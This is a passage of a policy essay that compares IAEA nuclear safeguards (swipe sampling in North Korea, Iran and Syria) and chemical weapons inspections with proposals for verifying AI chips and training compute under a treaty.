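Even long-lived atoms are useful only if they stay where inspectors can collect them. In *Swipe check* (Dixit 2016), Stephan Vogt, then head of the IAEA's environmental laboratory, compares a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where some speck always remains however well one cleans. The Iraqi evidence partly supports him, because uranium remained in the graphite after Iraq smashed and buried the calutrons. But Iraq hid its equipment in a hurry, and one such case does not show that cleaning always fails.

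### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May the country declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. Officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, one eightieth of a significant quantity, in one campaign in the spring of 1990. They said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and that they had dissolved the rods in a nearby plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

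The inspectors sampled the plutonium, material left in the process and the waste. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the operators were willing to help but had no proper way to reach the most radioactive waste. They improvised, and officials later said that some of them had received excessive radiation doses. Inspectors also wiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers had handled freshly purified plutonium at the end of the process.

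Those swipes could be dated. As at Tokai, some of the plutonium-241 had turned into americium-241 (half-life about 14 years). Chemical purification removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After t years, each remaining atom of plutonium-241 corresponds to 2^(t/14) atoms at the start. The atoms that have gone have become americium, whose own decay is slow enough to ignore here. Hence:

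americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

Three years after purification, the ratio is 2^(3/14) − 1, or about 0.16. It is about 0.10 after two years and 0.05 after one. A swipe taken in mid-1992 should therefore have shown a ratio of about 0.10 if the plutonium came from a 1990 campaign. A 10% error in a ratio of 0.16 changes the calculated age by only about three months, so a laboratory can readily tell one year from the next.

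According to Albright, the IAEA's analyses pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A mixed sample could have appeared to confirm North Korea's account. If a swipe contained equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991, its average ratio would be about 0.105, and the calculation would give a single date in 1990. Incomplete purification can also distort the date, because leftover americium makes plutonium look older than it is.

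A second contradiction, independent of the dates, came from the plutonium isotopes. Chemical separation does not change their proportions, so the product and the waste from the same batch of fuel should match. In North Korea, the plutonium in the waste and glove boxes contained a different share of plutonium-240 than the plutonium officials had presented. This implied that the plant had processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed, which suggested that it had yielded more plutonium.

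North Korea offered explanations for some of these inconsistencies. In 1975 its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and officials said waste from that work had mixed with the newer waste. They also said the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences in irradiation between fuel rods. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

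None of the ratios showed how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. A picogram left by a kilogram of plutonium looks the same as a picogram left by a gram. The inspectors considered whether North Korea had processed more fuel from the research reactor, which would have added at most a few tens of grams, or had removed more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have added several kilograms. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Agency officials told North Korea in January 1993 that they could not rule out additional plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms". Albright's upper range of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, relied on intelligence as well as the inspections.

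### Five tests and a hidden basement

Swipe sampling does best on the last of the five tests for a marker, because it needs no earlier record of the same object. Isotopes have the same masses and half-lives everywhere, so analysts could identify the waste of an Iraqi calutron without ever having seen one. A declaration still makes the result more informative. A separation date of 1989 at the Radiochemical Laboratory was incriminating because North Korea had said it separated plutonium there only in 1990.

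The method also does well on the first test, since the operator does not choose to leave the dust. However, it covers only work with nuclear material. Engineers can design a bomb or, as in South Africa, drill a test shaft without leaving any uranium behind. Plutonium and uranium do about as well as any trace could on the second test, persistence. The dating method is less advanced for uranium, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes dating uranium particles as a capability that its laboratories are still developing.

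Specificity, the fourth test, depends on the material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are very specific, while natural uranium is everywhere. A gram of ordinary soil contains about a microgram of it, a million times the picogram a laboratory can detect. Isotope ratios identify the material and its history but not who brought it to the site, which became the central dispute in Iran and Syria.

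Swipe sampling is weakest on the third test, spread, because outside a building the particles quickly become too dilute to detect. The IAEA has tried to search more widely. When inspections in Iraq resumed in 2002, it planned to monitor the country's rivers by drawing water through a filter for an hour at a time. Inspectors could also test water, air and plants for tritium, a form of hydrogen whose presence suggests a reactor is running. Such methods may narrow the search in a country the size of France, but inspectors can use swipe sampling only if they can get into the right room.

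In September 1992, inspectors in North Korea may have come close to evidence of hidden plutonium without being able to detect it. They visited a building under military control, about 50 metres long and some 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. It appeared to have one storey. They saw no sign of a basement and had no equipment that could have found one. Older satellite photographs showed two storeys. Somebody had since piled earth around the lower one, and two trenches had connected the building with the laboratory, as if for pipes. The IAEA suspected that the lower storey held tanks of waste from plutonium separation. Waste from an undeclared separation campaign could have proved that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

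The Agency asked to take samples below ground there and at a second suspected waste site, which North Korea had covered with earth and landscaped. North Korea refused, saying that both were military sites with no nuclear purpose and that the request relied on espionage. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board called for access, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement.

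The reactor's fuel offered another way to check the history. If the original fuel had stayed in place since 1986, as North Korea claimed, measurements of a few hundred rods from known positions could have confirmed it. In May 1994 the operators began to unload the reactor before the IAEA's safeguards measures were in place, and they worked so fast that inspectors lost the chance to select the rods. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead. The inspectors declined, because measurements could not settle the question unless they knew where in the reactor each rod had been. About a decade after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA still could not verify that it was complete.

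## Iran and Syria: what traces cannot settle

North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the two suspected waste sites. Iran did let inspectors sample three places where they suspected undeclared nuclear work. The inspectors found uranium at all three, but the dispute continued.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the episode. The IAEA had learned of at least some of the sites from other governments. It requested access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying at the time, and found anthropogenic uranium in the samples, meaning uranium that people have refined, enriched or irradiated, unlike the natural uranium in soil. Iran struggled to explain the particles and left some of the Agency's questions unanswered. It also claimed that one location had been inactive during a certain period, but the IAEA found this inconsistent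 with commercial satellite images.

The particles proved that processed uranium, or an object carrying uranium dust, had been at each site, but not that anyone had worked with uranium there. Equipment from a plant in another country can carry that plant's dust, and a container can pick up particles in one building and shed them in another. Isotope ratios do not change in transit, so they cannot show whether a particle formed at the site or was brought in.

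An invented example shows how much a positive sample leaves open. Suppose an inspector considers three possible histories of a warehouse: no connection with nuclear work (80% probable), storage of contaminated foreign equipment (10%) and undeclared work with uranium (10%). A swipe from an unconnected warehouse would contain processed uranium only through error, say once in 1,000 times. The chance is 60% if the warehouse stored contaminated equipment and 90% if it was used for undeclared work. If the swipe does contain processed uranium, the three probabilities become about 0.5%, 40% and 60%. The result nearly rules out an unconnected warehouse, but it shifts the odds of undeclared work against contaminated equipment only from 1:1 to 3:2.

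Ten more swipes from the same floor would add little, because equipment that shed one particle has probably shed many. To decide between the remaining explanations, inspectors would need the equipment itself, its shipping papers, or dust from the plant that supposedly used it before. They would usually have to ask the state for these.

In Iran the questions were still open in 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its board dated 4 June 2026, refers to a May 2025 assessment of the "possible presence" of undeclared nuclear material in the country. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The board did not have to establish what Iran had done with the uranium. As Baker points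 out, the Agency can report a state when it cannot verify compliance, without proof that the state has diverted anything.

Particles can be ambiguous at declared plants too. Suppose a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 60%, and a swipe there contains one particle at 80%. Gas centrifuges raise the enrichment in many small steps, and the level at the end of the chain can overshoot briefly when operators start the machines or change the flow. If the particle formed at the plant, some gas there reached 80%, but either a surge of a few minutes or a month of deliberate production could have left it. To determine which, inspectors can weigh and sample the product cylinders, compare them with the feed, and go through the operating records as they did in South Africa. All of this requires access to the plant.

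### A destroyed building in Syria

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. According to Baker, Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA only after the attack that the building had been an undeclared reactor, and named three more suspected sites. Several years later the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Inspectors could probably have settled the question in one visit while the building still stood, because a reactor's core, shielding and cooling system are hard to mistake for anything else.

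Samples from a suspected reactor are difficult to interpret if it was bombed before it started up. A reactor produces plutonium and other telltale isotopes only once it runs, so the most specific traces would not exist. A uranium particle in the rubble could have several sources, including the attack itself, because some munitions contain depleted uranium. If isotope ratios showed that the uranium was natural, they would rule out those munitions but would not establish what the building was for.

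Documents can help when dust samples are ambiguous. Syria told the IAEA that a shipment of material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. Baker takes cases like this as a sign that states find it hard to invent a credible cover story. A false explanation is suspicious, but inspectors cannot infer the true one from it alone.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to ask for a special inspection of a place the state has not declared. In practice, the agency reserves special inspections for cases where it already has credible evidence of a violation, and it did not carry one out in Syria after the bombing. This practice is nearly circular, because inspectors need evidence to get the access that would give them evidence. Governments created the Additional Protocol largely to lower this barrier.

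### How the IAEA draws a broader conclusion

Each year, the Agency has to decide what it can conclude about every state with safeguards. Its analysts compare each state's declarations with inspection results and other information, such as satellite images, published articles and reports from other governments.

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more to compare. The state also reports non-nuclear buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines and mills, closed facilities, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Suppose a workshop has made 1,000 centrifuges and the country's only enrichment plant contains 600. Unless inspectors find the other 400 in storage, someone may be building a second plant. Omissions also become more incriminating, because a state that must declare a centrifuge workshop has few peaceful reasons to leave it out,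 whereas without the Protocol it may be breaking no rule.

When the Agency finds an inconsistency, it normally asks the state for an explanation first. If the explanation does not satisfy the Agency, the Protocol lets inspectors visit almost any location in the country, generally at 24 hours' notice. At a location the state has not declared, they may at first take only environmental samples. If the results do not resolve the question, they may also inspect the location visually and use radiation detectors and other instruments. The negotiators may have expected samples to answer most questions, or they may simply have considered sampling less intrusive than letting inspectors look around.

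A state can say it is unable to admit inspectors to a particular place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at adjacent locations or in some other way. The usefulness of a neighbouring building depends on whether any particles have reached it.

If the Agency finds no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared in a state, it can draw the broader conclusion. In its newest statement, for 2025, it did so for 75 of the 138 eligible states. Baker gives 62 unfinished evaluations out of 131 for the year before the pandemic and 60 out of 132 for 2021, so the unfinished share has stayed just under half. A state can cooperate and still go without the conclusion. The European Union noted in June 2026 that Ukraine had again gone without it because inspectors could not reach some of its declared material.

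The conclusion also affects later inspections. Once the IAEA is confident that a state has no secret plants, it inspects the declared material less often and analyses fewer samples. The IAEA reasons that a state without such plants could not quickly turn stolen material into weapons. But if the conclusion is wrong, it will also be watching the declared stock less closely than it should.

The IAEA plans its sampling of declared material so that it would detect a diversion of the most sensitive material with a probability of 90 to 95%. It has no comparable figure for secret plants. Baker explains that the chance of detection is hard to quantify when part of the search consists of espionage and other unpublished work. For secret plants, D in the formula for a search that finds nothing is therefore a matter of judgement, and the absence of such plants is the finding that interests most governments.

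### Who finds the site

Part of the IAEA's confidence does rest on traces and on rarity, which limits the number of plants whose accounts inspectors have to balance. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. This suggests that the accounts deter diversion, although governments may have had other reasons to keep their weapons work away from inspectors. A secret plant is still risky, because one visit years later may expose it.

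However, a secret plant sheds particles even if no inspector comes near it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under comprehensive agreements without the Agency noticing, although uranium shed particles then just as it does now. In Iraq's case, inspectors were not yet taking swipe samples routinely. Syria is the clearer test, because swipe sampling had been routine for more than ten years by the time Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour. The inspectors did not know about the building, and Syria had not given them the wider access that the Protocol provides.

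Somebody has to tell inspectors where to look. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iran, it did so for the first two facilities. The Iranian government reported the third, the enrichment plant at Fordow, but only shortly before Western governments announced its existence, and reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence services knew about it. In the fourth country, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 war. The Agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the undeclared facilities in any of the four countries.

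Four countries are a small sample, and almost all of this history concerns states without an Additional Protocol in force. The history also leaves out any facility that both the inspectors and the intelligence agencies missed. But the pattern is plausible, because the Agency's resources are limited. Its inspectors worked in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua, and they collected an average of about five samples per state. At that rate they can check a specific site but cannot search a whole country.

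A tip would make a big difference in the invented country of 1,000 buildings, where fifty random visits had a 4.5% chance of finding a secret plant. Suppose an intelligence service lists ten buildings, and there is an 80% chance that the plant, if it exists, is among them. Visiting all ten then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of finding it. If the inspectors find nothing, an observer who thought the plant 20% likely to exist should lower that to about 6.5%, compared with about 19% after the random search. The calculation is weak because it relies on the 80% figure, which only the intelligence service can estimate.

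No treaty obliges governments to share intelligence, and they do so irregularly. They may be mistaken or may want to damage a rival, and other states cannot check a secret source, so an IAEA accusation that relied only on such a tip would not be credible. Swipe samples can turn one government's allegation into a finding that other governments accept, if inspectors reach the site while there is still something to sample.

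The Additional Protocol has a better record than the older agreements, with no known major failure, but Baker calls it nearly untested. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to build or run a secret plant for nuclear material while the Protocol applied to it. This may be because the Protocol deters cheating, or because governments with something to hide do not sign it, since many states do not regard it as an obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

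Iran is the partial exception. Baker credits the Protocol with exposing undeclared activities there, but says nobody knows how long before their discovery they took place. Iran first applied the Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, without ever bringing it into force, and later resumed applying it. If the uranium arrived at the three sites in years when Iran was not applying the Protocol, the samples are good evidence that traces last but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a new violation in time.

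### Iran without inspectors

Iran has since withdrawn most of the access on which these findings depended. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol. It also stopped following a rule that requires a state to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The earlier version of the rule normally let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Environmental sampling cannot replace visits to the workshops that make the parts, because that work does not use uranium. As a result, the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

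The IAEA says that without the Protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities. It could still check the declared material, and inspected almost every day until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding. The United States bombed three of the facilities on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran renounced the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

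Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June 2026 and again in September, but they had been to no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bomb damage explains only part of this. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, 13 were unaffected by the June 2025 strikes. Three of these are at Bushehr, and inspectors could not enter the other ten.

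The most serious gap concerns the stock of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, this amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and takes up only about 130 litres in that form, excluding containers. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, an account of the IAEA's November 2026 report, reports that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

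Satellite images have helped the IAEA only a little. They showed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water production plant. Early in 2026 they also showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles carried. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused, citing the military attacks. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. The IAEA had planned to examine the design and visit the plant in June 2025, but cancelled because of the war.

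In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. Without it, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted some. Fakti's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb. But inspectors who can visit only one site would be unlikely to find such evidence, so its absence should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that Iran is building one.

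Some of Iran's reasons for refusing access concern intelligence. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran objected that this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Inspectors need tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look, but a state has a better excuse for keeping them out if it associates them closely with those agencies.

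Grossi has proposed that inspections resume in small steps. If Iran agrees, inspectors can still take swipes at Fordow and Natanz, because uranium particles will remain there long after the dispute ends. The swipes may not reveal much, because inspectors already expect to find highly enriched particles at plants that made such uranium, and the explosions may have carried dust into places where nobody had worked with the material. To account for the 440.9 kg, inspectors will have to find the containers, weigh them and measure what is inside.

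## Plutonium, chemicals and chips: danger in the object or in its use

Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium would worry other governments even if nobody had moved the containers since June 2025. Enriching uranium is most of the work of making a bomb, so whoever has enough of it is already close to one. The hazard is intrinsic, meaning that possessing the material is dangerous whatever the owner is doing with it. AI chips have a use-dependent hazard. The same chip can forecast the weather and later help train a forbidden model, and nobody could tell which it was doing by looking at it.

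Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have lawful uses too. South Africa, for example, fuelled a research reactor with its own highly enriched uranium. A state under safeguards may own either material if it declares its stock. But the lawful uses are few and mostly confined to known facilities, and the owner could turn the material into a weapon within weeks. Inspectors who find a hidden stock therefore have reason for alarm even if they don't yet know its purpose.

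Even a single particle of weapons-grade uranium needs explaining in a country that has declared none, but an AI chip in a server room does not, because it may be used to design drugs or answer customers' questions.

In the warehouse example, finding a particle of processed uranium raised the probability of undeclared work from 10% to 60%. By contrast, suppose a country has 1,000 data centres with AI chips and one of them, nobody knows which, is training a forbidden model. Each has a 0.1% chance of being the one. If inspectors find AI chips at one data centre, its chance is still 0.1%, because the other 999 have them too.

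Finding an undeclared chip would be more informative if states had to declare them. If a treaty obliged states to report every AI chip, an unreported one would be a breach regardless of what it was computing, and inspectors could demand an explanation. However, the reason might have nothing to do with the computation, since the owner might have hidden the chip to avoid import duty, or a clerk might have left it off the list.

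### A treaty that bans purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with both kinds of hazard. Many poisons are also industrial raw materials, so the negotiators could not ban them outright. Article II instead defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This wording covers even poisons not yet invented, but it makes legality depend on intention, which inspectors cannot measure.

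Inspectors can check the condition about types and quantities. A waterworks can justify many tonnes of chlorine by the volume of water it disinfects, but no factory could justify the same amount of sarin, a nerve agent with no commercial use.

The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains sarin, mustard gas and other substances with little or no use except as weapons. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these substances in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine was also a weapon in that war, and although it is not in any schedule, a state that uses it to poison people violates the Convention.

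Even the treaty's numerical limits take account of purpose. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, a plant does not count as a weapons factory if it makes a weapons chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, the by-product is no more than 3% of the plant's total output, and the plant is open to inspection. A plant that produces 1,000 tonnes in total could therefore lawfully make up to 30 tonnes of the by-product, while a few kilograms of sarin in a shed would be a serious violation.

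### Sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons, but chemical attacks in the country continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. Three hit the rebel-held town of Ltamenah within a week in March 2017. The same investigators had to deal with sarin, which is hard to explain innocently, in two of the attacks and chlorine, which is in everyday use, in the other.

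An OPCW fact-finding team learned of the first attack partly by chance, while investigating a later one on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. Witnesses mentioned that a toxic chemical had also struck Ltamenah on 24 March. The team interviewed health workers, first responders and casualties, and received environmental samples from the sites of the attacks of 24 and 25 March (OPCW, 2018). In its report on the third attack, the OPCW (2017) noted that complete, direct and immediate access to a site gives investigators the best opportunity to collect evidence.

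Sarin breaks down in water, usually within hours or days, into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which has practically no other source. That acid breaks down much more slowly into methylphosphonic acid, which is very stable but can also come from other nerve agents and some flame retardants. The chemical evidence of sarin therefore becomes less specific with age, unlike a particle of plutonium.

Chlorine is much harder to trace. The gas disperses, and most of what reacts with soil or walls ends up as chloride, which is also in table salt. A high chloride reading near a hospital could have come from cleaning products.

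In June 2018 the fact-finding team concluded from witness testimony, the pattern of injuries and environmental samples that sarin had "very likely" been used as a weapon on 24 March and chlorine on 25 March (OPCW 2018). A second group, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work in June 2019 to determine who was responsible. In April 2020 it reported that the Syrian air force had carried out both attacks and a third on 30 March. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics, quotes its findings. Bombs containing sarin affected at least 16 people on 24 March and at least 60 on 30 March. On 25 March a helicopter dropped a cylinder that broke through the roof of the Ltamenah hospital and released chlorine, affecting at least 30.

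The cylinder is the more useful precedent for AI chips. Chlorine is ordinary in a hospital, but investigators could establish its purpose from the circumstances, because a helicopter had dropped the cylinder through the roof.

The laboratories could also help to identify who had used sarin. When the OPCW supervised the destruction of Syria's stockpile, its laboratories kept samples. In 2017 inspectors compared these with material from the Khan Shaykhun attack and found the same impurity in both. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that the Investigation and Identification Team found a chemical component linking the sarin used in Ltamenah to sarin produced by the Syrian government. Unless somebody else had obtained Syrian chemicals, the government must have kept some back or made more after 2013.

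Chemists can identify sarin without Syria's help, but they needed reference samples handed over by Syria to attribute it. The rest of the evidence came from flight data and witnesses. Al-Bab (2017) correctly wrote of Khan Shaykhun that the laboratory results had established what the weapon was, and that the main open question was who had used it.

A forbidden training run can use the same building, chips and cooling equipment as lawful work. Ansari points out that one cannot tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by a data centre's power consumption alone. Inspectors would need evidence about the computations themselves.

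### Should states treat chips like enriched uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) nevertheless proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence for each sale, buyers would report resales, and officials would verify the disposal of worn-out chips. The main purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper argues that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make, and that computing power largely determines what an AI model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

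That correlation is a good reason to care who has many chips, but it concerns computing power spent on training, so it does not make a chip dangerous when its owner uses it for something else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference elsewhere in the paper. They expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, and they recommend inspections so that states do not attack data centres that only run consumer services. Inspectors who found a hidden cylinder of weapons-grade uranium would not need to check how it was being used to know it was dangerous.

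AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Horowitz and Kahn, makes the fullest case against the comparison. They argue that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important political use of splitting the atom is the bomb, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, most of them unrelated to weapons. They add that AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more physicists, and governments do not regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons.

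Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable AI model. They call the comparison "imperfect" but still find it encouraging, because governments have managed a dangerous dual-use technology for decades by tracking its main physical input. To address the worry about ordinary users, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes limiting controls to the most advanced data-centre chips. He and his co-authors estimate that these make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the limit would spare almost everyone who owns a computer. It would not help an inspector in a large data centre tell lawful work from forbidden work, because the same chips can do both.

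The second disagreement is about scarcity. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a supplier who controls these can refuse to sell them. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI. They point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China and expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker chips. Belfield answers that rivals could not easily copy a supply chain that took decades and trillions of dollars to build. In 2024 he considered smuggling relatively minor. If he is right about the supply chain, states can register chips as they leave the factory, but it is uncertain how long this will remain possible.

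Sastry and colleagues raise another problem with their own analogy, which would remain even if chips were scarce. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A stolen bomb design is often of little use without the nuclear material, but a person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips. Some of the danger can therefore leave the data centre and remain after all its chips are gone. An account of the chips would not reveal that the weights had been copied, whereas the danger of plutonium stays in the material, and a theft leaves a shortfall in the holder's material balance.

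Horowitz and Kahn's third objection is that AI has no threshold like the first bomb. Even one old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider this unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this possibility. The two sides disagree less about today's chips than about what future models will be able to do. The lack of an agreed threshold also makes inspectors' work harder. The IAEA can judge a measurement error against the 8 kg of plutonium in a significant quantity, but nobody has established how many missing chips would be equally serious.

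*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes to the nonproliferation researcher Ian Stewart the further objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its development, which requires expensive equipment and a lot of energy. This is a good answer for the training of the largest models, but it does not cover a copied model running on a few machines or a specialised model that needed little computing power to develop.

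Stewart's main concern in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) is political. States built the nuclear safeguards system because they agreed that the threat was real and understood what it was. Stewart argued that nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world, and that governments would not act together until they agreed on the danger. Belfield responded the following year that the main governments already agreed that the most advanced AI could threaten national security. He accepted that scientists disagreed about future models, and he expected systematic testing to supply the evidence.

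General agreement about the danger would not be enough for verification, because inspectors need a definition of the forbidden activity before they can call anything suspicious. Governments broadly agree on what a nuclear weapon is, but "a dangerous model" could mean one trained with too much computing power, one trained on certain data, or one that turns out to have certain abilities. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation as a substitute, since they can limit it in advance.

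Horowitz and Kahn would give up the nuclear model and rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This suits a technology whose danger depends on its use, because regulators can set separate rules for its use in aircraft, loans or medical devices. But aviation regulators seldom have to look for activity that a country is hiding. If governments wanted to limit the training of the most powerful models everywhere, they would have to look for undeclared training, which a standards body would not be equipped to do. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, also consider nuclear technology and AI too different for the IAEA's model to work well. Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that use the comparison, replies that it is still useful despite such differences, because it can show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

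### Very large clusters

A large number of chips might be dangerous even though a single chip is not. Few organisations need 100,000 advanced AI chips connected in one cluster, and anyone who owns that many is unlikely to be using them for an ordinary purpose such as weather forecasting. The Convention's condition on quantities follows the same principle.

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. As Ansari recounts, a presidential order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal connections. The next administration revoked it in January 2025. A chip like Nvidia's H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the limit. Belfield gives 10^26 operations as the usual threshold in 2024 for subjecting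 a model to extra scrutiny. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would reach this total in about 29 days.

Suppose that 20 of the country's 1,000 data centres are this large, and that one of them is training the forbidden model, which cannot be trained in a smaller one. Checking for size narrows the search to those 20 and raises the probability that each is the one training the model from 0.1% to 5%. The other 19 are doing permitted work, since companies also use very large clusters to train permitted models and to run finished ones for millions of users. Size therefore gives inspectors a reason to examine a data centre, but they still have to examine it to find out whether it is training the forbidden model.

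Even this advantage would shrink as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose developers halve the number of operations needed for the same model every year, and chips double in speed every two years. These rates are invented, but the direction is realistic. After four years the model needs one sixteenth of the operations and each chip works four times as fast, so fewer than 1,600 new chips can do the work of the original 100,000 in the same time. If 400 of the country's data centres have that many chips, finding such a cluster raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.25%.

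The European Union's law on AI presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which multiplies it by 64 in three years. At that rate, a fixed threshold that catches only the leading models at first will catch many ordinary ones a few years later. If regulators raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models, they may miss a dangerous model that a developer has trained more efficiently, and if they lower it, they will have many more data centres to check.

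Nuclear inspectors have a much more stable threshold. Skilled designers can make a bomb with less plutonium than beginners can, but the physics of the chain reaction does not change, and the IAEA has used 8 kg as its threshold for decades.

Belfield partly answers the problem of the moving line. New generations of chips make older ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state that stockpiles chips has to keep buying new ones to stay among the leaders, and each purchase is another chance of detection. This works if the agreement is meant to restrain the most advanced developers. If it is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, old chips may be enough, and better algorithms will make them more useful every year. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

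Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode many controls on computing power. They suggest that such controls may delay the spread of an AI ability rather than prevent it, and that society should use the delay to prepare defences. Inspectors enforcing these controls would have to revise their definition of a suspicious cluster regularly. They would also have to include a date and a number of chips in any finding that a country had no undeclared cluster above the limit.

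## Counting the world's AI chips

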